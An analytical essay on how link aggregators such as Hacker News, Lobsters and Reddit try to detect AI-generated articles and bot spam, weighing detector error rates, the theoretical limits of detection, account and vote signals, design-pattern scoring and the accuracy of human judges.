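Aggregators link to web pages, which are messier than the passages in these tests. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured false positives on such pages much as Pew did, using copies that Common Crawl saved before 2022.

Pangram 4 flagged two of these 20,100 old pages, or about one in 10,000, even with "mixed" verdicts counted as flags. With only two errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 2,800 to one in 80,000. That range includes Pangram's own estimate of 0.0041%, or one in 24,000, from a million web documents, but not Graphite's figure of 1.84%, which later rewriting of old articles may have inflated.

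The free version of Pangram did far worse. The researchers had set its threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on standard test texts, but it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old web pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The mistakes clustered within domains, which suggests that the detector was reacting to page templates. For an aggregator, such clustering is worse than scattered errors, because the filter would block every article by a blogger whose page layout triggered the detector.

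Requiring two free detectors to agree would remove most of these errors but miss more generated text. Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars on the 1.77 million pages from before 2022 that were wholly or partly in English. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of them, or 0.3%, close to the number one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. On a benchmark of fully generated English, each detector alone caught about 72%, so requiring both to agree would catch only a little over half.

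Any test on old human text could be flawed, because the detector may have been trained on the same texts, labelled "human", and could be repeating those labels. VeryFinePrint (2026) calls this memorization in *Scanning for Pangram errors*. The Chicago audit could have this flaw, since it used public collections of news, blogs and reviews, and Pangram trained on millions of public documents from the same years.

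Detectors can be tested on private writing that they are unlikely to have been trained on. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a teacher describes running Pangram on 278 of his students' reading responses from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged none. A sample that small only rules out false positive rates above about 1%, but the result makes wholesale memorization a less likely explanation for the other results.

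### When a model has edited a person's draft

Calculating any of these error rates requires knowing who wrote each text. When a model rewords a person's draft, people disagree about whether the result should count as AI-generated. Different detectors give conflicting results on such texts, and sometimes a single detector gives inconsistent results.

Hacker News has classified some users' posts as generated when they didn't think they were using AI. In a reply to one user, dang wrote that he had traced a number of similar cases, and that most of those users turned out to be running their text through a tool such as a grammar checker. They didn't regard this as AI editing, but it was "leaving LLM imprints on their text". He added that it is impossible to know for sure, and that the site has to use imperfect measures because it is being inundated.

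Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, accepts that Pangram's false positive rate is low, but says that people who use a model as a writing assistant have probably seen Pangram rate their posts as 100% AI when they don't feel that's accurate.

Nature's *AI-detection tools have made huge leaps forward* (2026), published on 25 August, includes a test of AI-polished writing, which 张 (2026) recounts in *AI与人* for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, wrote an article herself, used AI to polish it while revising, and then had a human editor go over it. An older version of Pangram scored it as 100% AI-generated, and Pangram 4 scored it as 96%. The company explained that this does not mean a model wrote 96% of the words, but a reader who sees "96% AI" beside a headline is unlikely to know that.

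Sources disagree on how often this happens. The academic-integrity study tested scientific abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, before chatbots could have helped write them. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a model lightly refined them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, although some of those authors may already have used AI. According to eesel AI, Pangram's own tests give a rate of 0.01% for AI-polished human writing.

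Much of this gap comes from what each test counted. Pangram's figure covers only texts that received its most serious label, "fully AI", and excludes essays labelled lightly or moderately assisted. The study on abstracts counted every score above 0.5. Pangram also used student writing edited with Grammarly, Apple Intelligence and Gemini, and some of those tools may have changed only a few words, whereas a model asked to refine a 200-word abstract can rewrite every sentence. Both results can be right, and a site could get results close to either depending on which labels it acts on.

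False positive rates on admissions essays also depend on which labels count as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both had very low false positive rates when only an "AI" verdict counted. Pangram's rate was much higher when "mixed" verdicts counted too, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when lower-confidence verdicts were included. A site would therefore find most of the AI-edited text, and most of the human authors it wrongly flagged, under the middle labels.

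Detectors also differ in how often they flag text that people wrote with AI. Visokay and colleagues tested 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current models, which had typically supplied about three-quarters of the words. The free version of Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. A site that wants to allow AI-assisted writing might prefer Binoculars, even though it detected less of the AI use.

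A detector's verdict can depend on how much of a text it is given. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) describes how a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. Pangram rated one section of about 300 words as 100% AI and the complete essay of about 5,000 words as 100% human, both with high confidence. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those as human too. He says that no model has written or edited anything he publishes. According to 张, a passage in Nature's test could also score differently on its own than inside its article.

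A moderator should run the whole article through the detector and distrust screenshots of the result for a single paragraph. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 sections of 300 words. An accuser who checks them one at a time gives the detector 16 chances to make a mistake, and will naturally post the result that looks worst.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, cited by Chambers and Kelley, which found that several popular detectors were more likely to flag non-native English writers. Their writing tends to be low in perplexity and burstiness, the two measures many early detectors relied on. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, responded that it had found a significant difference only in texts under 300 words.

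Detectors trained on examples don't depend directly on perplexity, so they don't necessarily share its bias against non-native English, but there is less evidence that they avoid this bias than that they are accurate overall. Pangram's model card says that version 3.3 produces fewer false positives on non-native English than the earlier version did. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, reports a test by the blogger Cremieux on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, which counts against the claim that it mistakes careful African English for AI. However, Whitcomb is a partisan in this argument, and published essayists may write differently from a programmer describing a side project in her third language.

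Non-native writers face another risk that a better detector won't remove. They have more reason than most to use AI for translation or polishing, and 张 notes that this can make their articles more likely to be flagged. In those cases the detector has correctly detected a model's wording. Each site must decide whether that should keep an article off the front page, but a strict rule would mostly penalize people who find English hard.

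Chambers and Kelley gathered their Reddit posts to test whether detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI. They compared 13 communities for autistic people with 12 general ones where people post similar long personal stories, and kept one post per author. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism communities and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism communities were shorter, and short posts are flagged more often, so the researchers repeated the test on the first 300 words of about 33,000 longer posts. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

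The second difference is large in relative terms, with the odds of a flag about 50% higher, but it amounts to five extra posts in every 1,000. The grouping is approximate, because anyone can post in either kind of community. Some posts are also recent enough that a chatbot may have written them. The larger limitation is the detector, which OpenAI built in 2019 to recognize GPT-2. Few sites would choose it now, and the study doesn't show whether Pangram or GPTZero has the same tendency. The study is a good reason to test them, and its method would work just as well with a current detector.

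### Whether detection must eventually fail

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in 2023 that any possible detector faces a limit that depends on how much human and machine writing differ. They measure this difference by total variation distance, or TV. For any collection of possible texts, a machine-written text has some probability of belonging to it, and so does a human-written text. TV is the largest gap between those two probabilities across all collections. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

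The share of AI-generated texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of AI-generated and human-written texts. This distance ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If it is 0.5, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 51% of AI-generated texts.

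The limit on AUROC follows from this. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of AI-generated texts caught against the false positive rate, as the threshold goes from strict to lenient. When TV is 0.5, the best possible curve starts at a height of 0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 as the false positive rate reaches 0.5, and stays there. The first half of the area is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375, and the second half is 0.5 × 1, which makes 0.875 in total. The general formula is:

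AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

One argument is that as models learn to write more like people, the total variation distance between human and AI text will shrink, and the highest AUROC any detector can achieve will fall towards 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year that TV depends on how much text the detector gets to read. Unless human and machine writing are exactly alike, small differences add up over a longer text or several samples from the same source. Suppose a model uses some turn of phrase in 60% of its paragraphs, and people use it in 10% of theirs. A detector that only counts this phrase would do as follows, if the paragraphs are independent:

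| Paragraphs read | TV | Ceiling on AUROC | AUROC from counting the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.986 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

The two positions are mathematically compatible. They differ over how close machine writing will get to human writing, which the formula doesn't predict. Existing audits can show that the two kinds of writing are still far apart. Pangram's AUROC of 0.9998 on GPT-4.1's blog posts, which averaged about 200 words, is possible only if TV for those texts was at least 0.98. A poor result wouldn't show that machine and human writing are close, because a better detector might have succeeded on the same texts.

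The total variation distance between human and AI-generated text, a measure of how much the two differ statistically, doesn't have to shrink as models become more capable. It depends largely on the chatbot style that later training adds, which companies could change if they wanted to. Pessimists about detection have a stronger case with lightly edited text. If a model has corrected two commas in an essay, the result is practically the same as the draft, and no amount of reading will reveal much.

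The reply is also weaker when an author's paragraphs resemble one another. Suppose one person in ten uses the telltale phrase in every paragraph and everyone else never uses it. A detector that reads ten paragraphs will still flag that person, with more confidence than if it had read only one. An aggregator could make the same mistake by checking ten articles from one blog instead of a single article. If the blog has posts from before ChatGPT, the aggregator can run the detector on those too. If it flags them, it is probably reacting to the author's natural style.

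## Signals from accounts, links and votes

An aggregator has information that a text detector lacks, such as that the submitting account is an hour old or that the same five accounts have upvoted every link to a certain domain. This information helps because submitting generated articles in bulk takes many accounts and often false votes, which leave traces that ordinary use doesn't, though it doesn't show who or what wrote the text.

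Metadata will miss some machine-written articles however well a site uses it. If someone who joined ten years ago has a chatbot write one blog post and submits it under her usual name, her account, domain and votes will all look normal.

### Account age and history

New accounts are more suspicious than old ones because banned spammers come back under new names and other people register only to promote something. A site can easily check an account's age.

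Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) compares about 700 of the latest Hacker News comments from newly registered accounts with about 700 of the latest from all accounts, taken from the site's public lists in February 2026. Em dashes, arrows or similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the comments from new accounts and 1.83% of those from all accounts. Chatbots often use these symbols, which most keyboards have no key for.

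The gap gives a rough minimum for how many newcomers' comments are machine-written. Call that share x. If a fraction m of machine-written comments and a fraction h of newcomers' human-written ones contain the symbols, then:

17.47% = x × m + (1 − x) × h

x = (17.47% − h) / (m − h)

The result is lowest if every machine-written comment contains a symbol, so that m is 100%. If human newcomers also type like everyone else, h is 1.83%, and x is (17.47 − 1.83) / (100 − 1.83), or about 16%. Many generated comments have no arrows or em dashes, so the real share would be higher. But it would be lower if human newcomers use the symbols more than other people do:

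| Share of newcomers' human comments with the symbols | Machine-written share if all machine comments have them | If half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83% | 16% | 32% |
| 5% | 13% | 28% |
| 10% | 8% | 19% |
| 17.47% | 0% | 0% |

With 700 comments in each group, the 16% could be anywhere from about 13% to 19% because of chance. The range is wider if a few busy accounts wrote many of the comments.

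The assumption that human newcomers type like everyone else is harder to check. Autocorrect on phones and Macs often turns two hyphens into an em dash, but this is a weak explanation for the difference because established users own those devices too. It also doesn't explain the other symbols. According to a comment in the Hacker News discussion, new accounts were still six times as likely to use arrows and bullets when em dashes were left out. Newcomers' choice of topics is a better reason to doubt the assumption. Marginalia found that 18.67% of their comments mentioned AI, compared with 11.8% of comments generally. People who join to announce a product may well have always written like advertisers, with arrows and tidy bullets.

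Older comments allow a partial test of the assumption. Symbiote, a Hacker News user, searched the site's public archive and found an em dash in 34,657 of about 4.06 million comments from 2022, or 0.85%, compared with 1.4% in 2025. If newcomers wrote a tenth of the 2022 comments, at most 8.5% of theirs could have contained an em dash, even if nobody else used one. If they wrote a twentieth, the limit rises to 17%. So unless newcomers write a very small share of the site's comments, they can't always have used em dashes at anything like today's rate. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, since Symbiote gave no separate figure for new accounts and didn't count arrows. Counting both symbols in newcomers' comments from 2021 would mostly settle the question.

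Even a sound estimate would include AI-edited comments. In the discussion under todsacerdoti's *New accounts on HN more likely to use em-dashes*, the user eongchen wrote that he uses AI to polish his professional writing, including that comment, and that em dashes are the first thing he removes. As more people remove these symbols, they will become less useful as a signal. The estimate also doesn't apply to submissions, because Marginalia looked only at comments.

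Account age alone makes a poor filter. If 16% of newcomers' comments are machine-written, a site that hid every newcomer's comments would hide about five human comments for each machine-written one. It would also discourage the people it needs to replace members who leave.

Account age becomes a weaker signal over time because accounts age without any effort. A spammer who registers 100 accounts today can satisfy a 70-day rule, like the one Lobsters applies to unfamiliar domains, just by waiting. Requiring a history of normal activity makes this harder, but language models can supply the activity. Mashable's report on companies that plant brand mentions on Reddit describes accounts built to pass as human, with posting histories and natural-looking engagement. Old accounts are also for sale. One Hacker News user says he gets several offers a year to join spam rings with his 20-year-old Reddit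 account.

Reddit has made it harder for its volunteer moderators to check users' posting histories by introducing a setting that lets users hide their past posts. By August 2025, moderators had noticed bot farms using it, according to PPC Land (2026). Reddit's own software still has access to the hidden posts.

### The Show HN restriction

In early March 2026, Hacker News users were asking for limits on new accounts. Key Discussions' *Hacker News moves toward restricting Show HN posts* (2026) noted on 9 March that one such request had more than 600 upvotes and that the site's top moderator, dang, was discussing how to slow the flow of Show HN posts. The site soon began blocking some newer accounts from posting in the category. The number of Show HN posts dipped that March, which dang has linked to the introduction of the page that blocked accounts now see.

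A newcomer quoted the Show HN restriction message in the discussion under upwindchange's *Can anyone point me to a ShowHN first post policy documentation*. According to the message, the restriction is temporary and was caused by "a massive influx, mostly by users who aren't yet familiar with the site". Newcomers should first get to know the community and contribute to it, after which an occasional Show HN will be fine. The message doesn't mention AI or how many days or points would lift the restriction.

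The moderators deliberately leave out the numbers. When a user asked how the restriction worked, the moderators replied that any details would become steps on a checklist for promoting projects on Hacker News. If the rule were 30 days and 50 karma, for example, people writing product launch guides would tell readers to register a month early and collect 50 points. The site would then get the same projects, plus many insincere comments.

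Secrecy about the limit is harder on honest newcomers than on spammers. A spammer with 50 accounts can post from each to find out roughly where the limit lies. Upwindchange had only one account, and wanted to post an open-source tool he had been developing for almost a year that lets AI operate a web browser. He found the explanation vague and asked what he had to do to qualify. People advised him to email the moderators, and one said that other new accounts with little karma had recently managed to post. Then another user, DetroitThrow, offered to submit the project for him, and he accepted.

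That offer was friendly, but it also shows an easy way around the rule, which checks the account that submits a project, not the person who made it. Dang had written that there was "no obvious way to exclude" generated projects and that he didn't want a crackdown, because the site should welcome new users and teach them to contribute. The site can't measure whether a project was generated, so the restriction relies on how new the account is. It therefore blocks a newcomer's hand-written compiler but allows a program that an established member generated.

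### Posting rate

An aggregator can count the long original articles an account submits each day. An account that submits six in a day either wrote some of them earlier or didn't write them all. The aggregator can also count how often a blog publishes, though the blog's author can change the dates on its posts.

Honest people sometimes post quickly too, particularly in a lively discussion. In *Why are 5 comments/day “posting too fast”*, the user RjQoLCOSwiIKfpm complained that Hacker News had blocked a reply and told them to slow down, although the account had posted only five comments that day, the last more than two hours earlier. The user had searched for the limit and found nothing, presumably because it is kept secret for the same reason as the Show HN threshold.

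Rate limits apply to each account separately, so a spammer can avoid them by using more accounts. A hundred generated articles a day look ordinary if they come from a hundred accounts. Rate limits are still worth having because each extra account takes some work to create and maintain. They don't stop people who submit one generated article a day, which is a normal rate for an enthusiastic blogger.

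### Invitation chains

Lobsters makes extra accounts harder to get by requiring an invitation from a member, and it publishes the tree of who invited whom. Suppose Ben invites Carl, Dora and Emil. If Carl and Dora turn out to be spammers, a moderator has a reason to look at Emil and to ask Ben how he knows all three. On a site with open registration, the three accounts would have no visible connection.

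The invitation chain helps because members are careful about whom they vouch for if they could lose their own standing over a bad choice. Invitations also slow down anyone who wants hundreds of accounts, since each account requires persuading or deceiving a member.

Requiring invitations puts people who don't know any members at a disadvantage. A self-taught programmer in a small town may have more to contribute than a member's colleague, but the colleague can get an invitation more easily. Invitations are also one reason a site stays small, which is acceptable for Lobsters but probably not for a company that depends on advertising.

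Invitations work much better against spammers than against generated prose. A chain of invitations can show that a member is a real person whom another member trusts, but such people also use chatbots. Lobsters had enough trouble with generated submissions that a member proposed a new kind of flag for them, even though everyone who posted them had been invited. Members can also sell invitations or have their accounts stolen, and every account further down the chain then looks legitimate until someone investigates.

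### Domains and blocklists

A domain's history is evidence about its next article. If readers have flagged eight of the last ten links to a blog, the eleventh deserves a closer look. Domain reputation is particularly useful against content farms, which publish many generated articles on one domain.

Hacker News filters submissions using the history of both the domain and the submitter. According to advice that circulates on the site, apparently from its moderators, the software adapts to an account's past submissions, so people whose own articles get filtered can recover by submitting interesting links from a variety of other sites. Links to big sites such as YouTube, Twitter and Medium don't help, because the software groups them with promotional posts.

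Large publishing platforms are difficult to judge as a single domain. Pangram rated 31% of the long Medium posts in its browsing data as fully AI-generated, so a penalty on all of Medium would affect about two other posts for every one rated that way. Treating each author's address separately is fairer, but most of those addresses have no history, and a spammer can create another for free. Even a custom domain costs only about as much as lunch. Sites can distrust every unfamiliar domain, as Lobsters does when newer members submit links, but this would also delay posts from personal blogs, such as a programmer's article about her database failure.

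A blocklist rejects everything from the accounts or domains on it. The longest-running one on Reddit was BotDefense, a volunteer project that listed accounts. It began in 2019 with 879 bot accounts, most of them annoying rather than malicious. The list grew as people began running bots to collect karma for later spam and scams. Volunteers spent what they called countless hours reviewing accounts and appeals. They typically unbanned about four accounts a month, and said that most appeals came from people who were definitely running bots.

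The low figure of four corrections a month counts only people who noticed the ban, appealed and won. It isn't a false positive rate, because it leaves out any innocent users who gave up. BotDefense has since closed. A blocklist needs constant updating because spammers move to new names and innocent people buy old domains.

### Votes that arrive together

An aggregator can see which accounts vote for the same stories, how soon after submission they vote, and whether they share an internet address. Suppose five accounts each upvote one new story in 50. If they chose independently, all five would upvote the same story about once in every 312 million stories (50⁵). If all five upvote the same three stories in a week, something is coordinating them.

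Votes that look coordinated may be innocent. Five colleagues who share links in an office chat will produce the same pattern as a voting ring, and a popular newsletter can send hundreds of readers to one story within minutes. Shirriff's article fell off the Hacker News front page because the software mistook its votes for those of a voting ring.

The person who benefits from false votes may not have arranged them. Jeff Geerling's *I almost got banned from Hacker News* reproduces an email he received in 2022 from dang, the site's moderator. In the email, dang told him that a story from his blog had been heavily upvoted by a criminal service that stole Hacker News users' accounts and sold votes and comments from them. If a site automatically banned authors whose stories received such votes, anyone could get a rival banned by buying votes for the rival's stories.

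Stolen accounts also undermine the simplest defence, which is to ignore votes from new users. Hacker News has an alternative front page, /classic, that counts only votes from old accounts. The user antirez wrote in todsacerdoti's thread that this page was becoming "every day more compelling". The page would exclude votes from accounts that a spammer registered last week, but it would fully count votes from a stolen account created in 2012.

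Digg, a well-known link aggregator of the 2000s, failed to control false activity when it relaunched. It opened a public test version in early 2026 and shut it in March. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, quoted in *Digg Relaunch Fails* (Sdinfoserv, 2026), explained that spammers had noticed that Google still treated links from Digg as valuable, and they arrived within hours. Chowdhry, in *Digg*, reports that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors. Mezzell told users that a community platform loses its foundation "when you can't trust that the votes, the comments, and the engagement" are real.

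Digg's trouble with bots shows how exposed a new aggregator is. Every account is new, so account age can't distinguish bots from people, and there are too few genuine votes to outweigh the false ones. But Reuters reported that Digg had also failed to establish itself against larger platforms, and a company that is laying off staff has a motive to blame attackers. Perez reported in *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed* that Digg later came back as an AI news aggregator that tracks influential people.

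### Reddit's automated defences and human checks

Reddit has two decades of data on how accounts behave, and it combines many of these signals. Social Media Today quotes the company as saying that it examines signals "right when an account is created" to stop suspicious users before they can post. For those who get through, it uses language models to find subtle patterns of coordinated behaviour and artificial hype that its older systems missed.

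Reddit says, and Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* also reports, that the company catches about 25,000 spam posts and comments and revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes every day, or roughly 80 votes for each post or comment caught. The company also blocks up to 23 million spam views a day, counting each time a user would otherwise have seen spam.

These figures all count spam and manipulation, not AI-generated text. A marketer's hand-typed advertisement belongs in the 25,000, but an AI-generated essay from a sincere user doesn't. The figures also don't show how accurate the system is, since a filter that caught 25,000 innocent posts a day could produce the same total. Reports of the improvement conflict. Engadget says spam exposure fell 20% from one quarter to the next, while Social Media Today says it fell 20% over a year. Engadget gives 40% as the reduction in users' exposure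 to harmful content, while Social Media Today gives it as the reduction in false positives.

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would also give permitted bots a visible "App" label and require some other accounts that seem automated to show that a human runs them (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). Unusually rapid posting or technical anomalies can trigger this check, according to TechSpot, though most users should never see it.

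Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* lists Face ID and passkeys as the first ways to verify that a human runs an account. A passkey is a login key stored on a device, which the owner usually unlocks with a face, fingerprint or PIN. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail verification. It was also considering World ID, which identifies people by scanning them with a device called an orb.

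The main drawback for honest users is reduced privacy, which matters because many people use Reddit to discuss things they would not say under their own names. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports Huffman's promise that no system would reveal a user's real identity to Reddit, or the user's Reddit name and activity to an outside company. However, Dataconomy notes that under age-verification laws, users in Britain, Australia and some American states may have to show government identification, which Reddit says is not its preferred method.

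A passkey shows that somebody unlocked a device, not that they wrote the post. Unless Reddit limits how many accounts one device can verify, a spammer with several phones could verify many accounts by hand, though this would be slower and more expensive than running the accounts unattended.

Reddit does not intend its check for a real person to catch generated writing, and its policy allows people to write with AI. *Reddit's bot crisis forces reckoning on anonymity* (2026) quotes Huffman calling this "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". He said the current focus was on making sure a real person was behind each account. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's article and unlocks her phone when asked passes the check, so an aggregator that wanted to exclude generated articles would need an additional method.

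### The look of the linked page

Coding tools such as Claude Code produce recurring patterns in design as well as in prose. Krebs set out to measure the design patterns in 2026, in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, after noticing that many Show HN projects had the same sterile look. He asked designers what they considered typical of AI and turned their answers into 16 checks for features such as a centred headline in the Inter typeface, a shade he calls "VibeCode Purple", coloured borders along one edge of a box, and rows of identical boxes with an icon at the top of each.

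Krebs's program opened each project's page in an automated browser and ran 16 checks on the page's structure and styling. The checks are deterministic: they follow fixed rules and always give the same result for the same page. Krebs deliberately avoided asking a language model to judge screenshots. Of 1,590 recent submissions, 347 (22%) triggered at least four checks, 508 (32%) triggered two or three, and 735 (46%) triggered one or none.

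Krebs checked some results by hand and put false positives at "maybe 5-10%", but didn't say what the percentage refers to. Suppose it means that each check wrongly flags 5% of pages, independently of the others. A page with none of the patterns would then have a 0.7% chance of triggering four or more checks and an 18% chance of triggering two or three. At 10%, those chances rise to 7% and 42%. Under this reading, errors could explain much of the middle group but not most of the top one.

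Even a correctly identified pattern doesn't prove that an AI tool designed the page. People also use the Inter typeface and purple gradients, and models must have learned these habits from existing pages. Krebs points out that side projects also looked alike before AI, when many used Bootstrap, a free set of page components. Running the same checks on archived Show HN pages from 2021 would show how often human designers trigger them, just as older comments could test whether em dashes indicate AI writing.

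Even a perfectly accurate score would only detect the use of a design tool. A project could score high because its programmer wrote a database engine by hand but had a model make the home page, while an entirely generated program presented on a plain page could score zero. On Hacker News, the headline on Krebs's article originally described Show HN submissions as "mostly vibe-coded". After a reader objected that the article was about visual design, the headline was changed to say that they mostly had the same vibe-coded look. Krebs considers the look uninspired rather than bad. A filter based on the look would mainly penalize people who can't design or would rather work on something else.

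It would also need constant revision. Impeccable's *The visible tells of AI design*, a catalogue with 41 automatic rules, notes that each wave of AI-generated pages settles on a recognizable style, such as purple gradients and neon glows, and that the style then changes. *unslop-ui*, a free add-on for Claude that appeared in June 2026, finds and removes the patterns that make a website look AI-generated. Its developer ranked them by how often people complained about them in about 3.2 million Reddit posts. Krebs has published his code and lets anyone scan a site with it, so a submitter can keep adjusting a page until it passes.

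## Readers and moderators as detectors

Hacker News has a lot of data about who submitted an article but very little about its prose. Its users do read some of what they vote on, and many are sure they can recognize a chatbot's writing. Some can, but a user's confidence is a poor predictor of their accuracy.

### Experienced and inexperienced judges

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers $2 an article to decide whether a person or a language model had written it, rate their confidence and explain the decision. The 300 articles were English nonfiction of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as *Scientific American*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

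Nine people judged the first 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the nine either didn't use language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They recognized 57% of the generated articles but also suspected about 52% of the human ones, which is hardly better than chance. The other five, who regularly used models for writing and editing, recognized 93% of the generated articles and wrongly suspected 3% or 4% of the human ones. They were only slightly more confident than the first group, averaging 4.4 out of 5 compared with 4.0.

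Only the five experienced judges did the remaining four rounds. These used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased text from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro again with a list of machine habits to avoid, which the researchers had compiled from the judges' own advice. Over all 300 articles, the results were:

| Judge | Generated articles recognized | Human articles wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
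| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 0% |

The judges' majority vote was wrong about one article in 300. Judge 3 did well until the test included articles generated by o1-pro, then recognized 5 of the 30 plain ones and none of the disguised ones, because Judge 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. The majority vote remained accurate because the judges looked for different things. One noticed that the people in generated articles were very often called Emily or Sarah, and another checked whether quotations sounded like speech.

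The experienced judges mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure (such as constant lists of three) in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, and a lack of originality in 24%. They knew which words models overuse, while the inexperienced judges distrusted any fancy word. The inexperienced judges also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to accuse many human authors. The experienced judges sometimes accused human authors too, and 31% of their explanations in those cases mentioned vocabulary, typically because the person had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

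These five were not typical even of people who use chatbots a lot. The researchers found one excellent judge, recruited four more with similar backgrounds, and gave none of them feedback. Even with a perfect record on 150 human articles, their false positive rate could be up to about 2%. Using models only for tasks other than writing didn't help people detect AI text. That is a problem for Hacker News, because a programmer who has a model write code all day may be no better at recognizing its essays than someone who has never used a chatbot.

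### Newer tests, older models

*Frontier models need only one text* is the nearest thing to a follow-up and comes from a group that includes all three researchers, but it tests models rather than people as judges. Other recent studies tested people, but mostly with models that are now old.

*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts and found that participants could not tell human writing from the output of any of six models, some of them small enough to run on a home computer. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) separated true stories from false ones and found that participants correctly identified the origin of 58.6% of the AI-written fakes but only 44.6% of the truthful AI texts. The lower figure is more worrying for a programming site, where accurate generated articles are probably more common than false ones.

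The 19 annotators in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026) averaged 87.6% accuracy over 16 datasets in nine languages, which seems to contradict the other two studies. But that study was designed to find the upper limit of human ability, while the other two measured ordinary participants, and Russell and colleagues had already found both results in one group of nine people. How well experienced readers do with the models of late 2026 is still unknown. Software still recognizes those models' default style easily, which suggests that an attentive person could too.

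In July 2026, dang described the situation as an arms race in which models train on people and people train on models. He wrote that readers "are developing allergic sensitivities" to language that sounds machine-made, and that once the allergy starts, they put the article in a low-status category. Some users disliked the word "allergy" because it suggested that the problem was with the audience. One of them, tripzilch, argued that a strange design decision is worth discussing when a person made it, and that an article with no person behind it gives a discussion site nothing to discuss.

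### What several suspicions are worth

Suppose that 10% of submissions are AI-generated, so the odds for a random one are 1 to 9. Each reader who suspects an article multiplies those odds by the rate at which such readers recognize generated text, divided by the rate at which they wrongly suspect human text. This ratio is about 15.5 (86.9 / 5.6) for the average experienced judge in the 2025 study and about 1.1 (56.7 / 51.7) for the inexperienced ones.

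| Who suspects the article | Chance that it is AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked yet | 10% |
| One inexperienced reader | 11% |
| Ten inexperienced readers | 22% |
| One experienced reader | 63% |
| Two experienced readers | 96% |

Two good readers are worth far more than ten poor ones, but the site can't easily tell them apart.

The table also assumes that readers judge separately and that everyone who looked became suspicious. Neither is true of a popular story. Someone who has just read a comment calling the article slop will look for evidence of it. And if 100 experienced readers open a human-written article, on average five or six will suspect that it was generated. If those five or six all flagged it, a site that acted on five flags would punish the author for having a large audience. The share of readers who object is much better evidence than the number, since about 87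 of the same 100 would suspect a generated article. But an aggregator that doesn't track clicks on outside links can only guess how many people read an article.

A large number of reports may also come from very few people. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,882 notices that English Wikipedia's editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI-generated text. Three of the 797 editors placed about 70% of the notices whose author the researchers could identify. If one of the three is mistaken about what AI writing looks like, that mistake could affect the notices on thousands of pages.

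### Votes, comments, tags and flags

Votes are the least informative way for readers to signal that they suspect an article is AI-generated. A Hacker News reader who recognizes a generated article can decline to upvote it, but readers who find the subject dull also don't upvote it, so the site can't distinguish suspicion from lack of interest.

Comments at least give the reason, but they arrive late and appear only in the discussion thread. A user of the discussion site Tildes complained in *how i feel about llm ai writing* that generated pieces now reach the Hacker News front page with hundreds of comments. The user said there is always a popular comment identifying the piece as slop, "but you have to scroll to find it". People who go straight from the front page to the article never see the warning.

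Lobsters members were stretching existing labels to cover machine-written posts, tagging them "vibecoding" or flagging them as spam. *Proposal*, the February 2026 request for an "AI generated" flag, considered spam the correct label because such posts waste readers' attention as content farms did, but accepted that it confused members who had not learned to recognize machine prose. The "vibecoding" tag could have marked interesting work on programming with language models, but with machine-written posts mixed in, members who followed it got the junk and those who hid it lost the good articles too.

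A separate flag would fix both labels, and the author thought it would also teach other members what machine text looks like. That works only if the flaggers are right, since novices who learn from mistaken flags will repeat the mistakes. The community was also a difficult place to collect neutral reports. In a Hacker News discussion of *Proposal*, one user said Lobsters was polarizing into two groups, one of which disliked AI, usually for ethical reasons, and criticized it under every post that mentioned it. Some of that group would presumably use an "AI generated" flag on articles that were only about AI.

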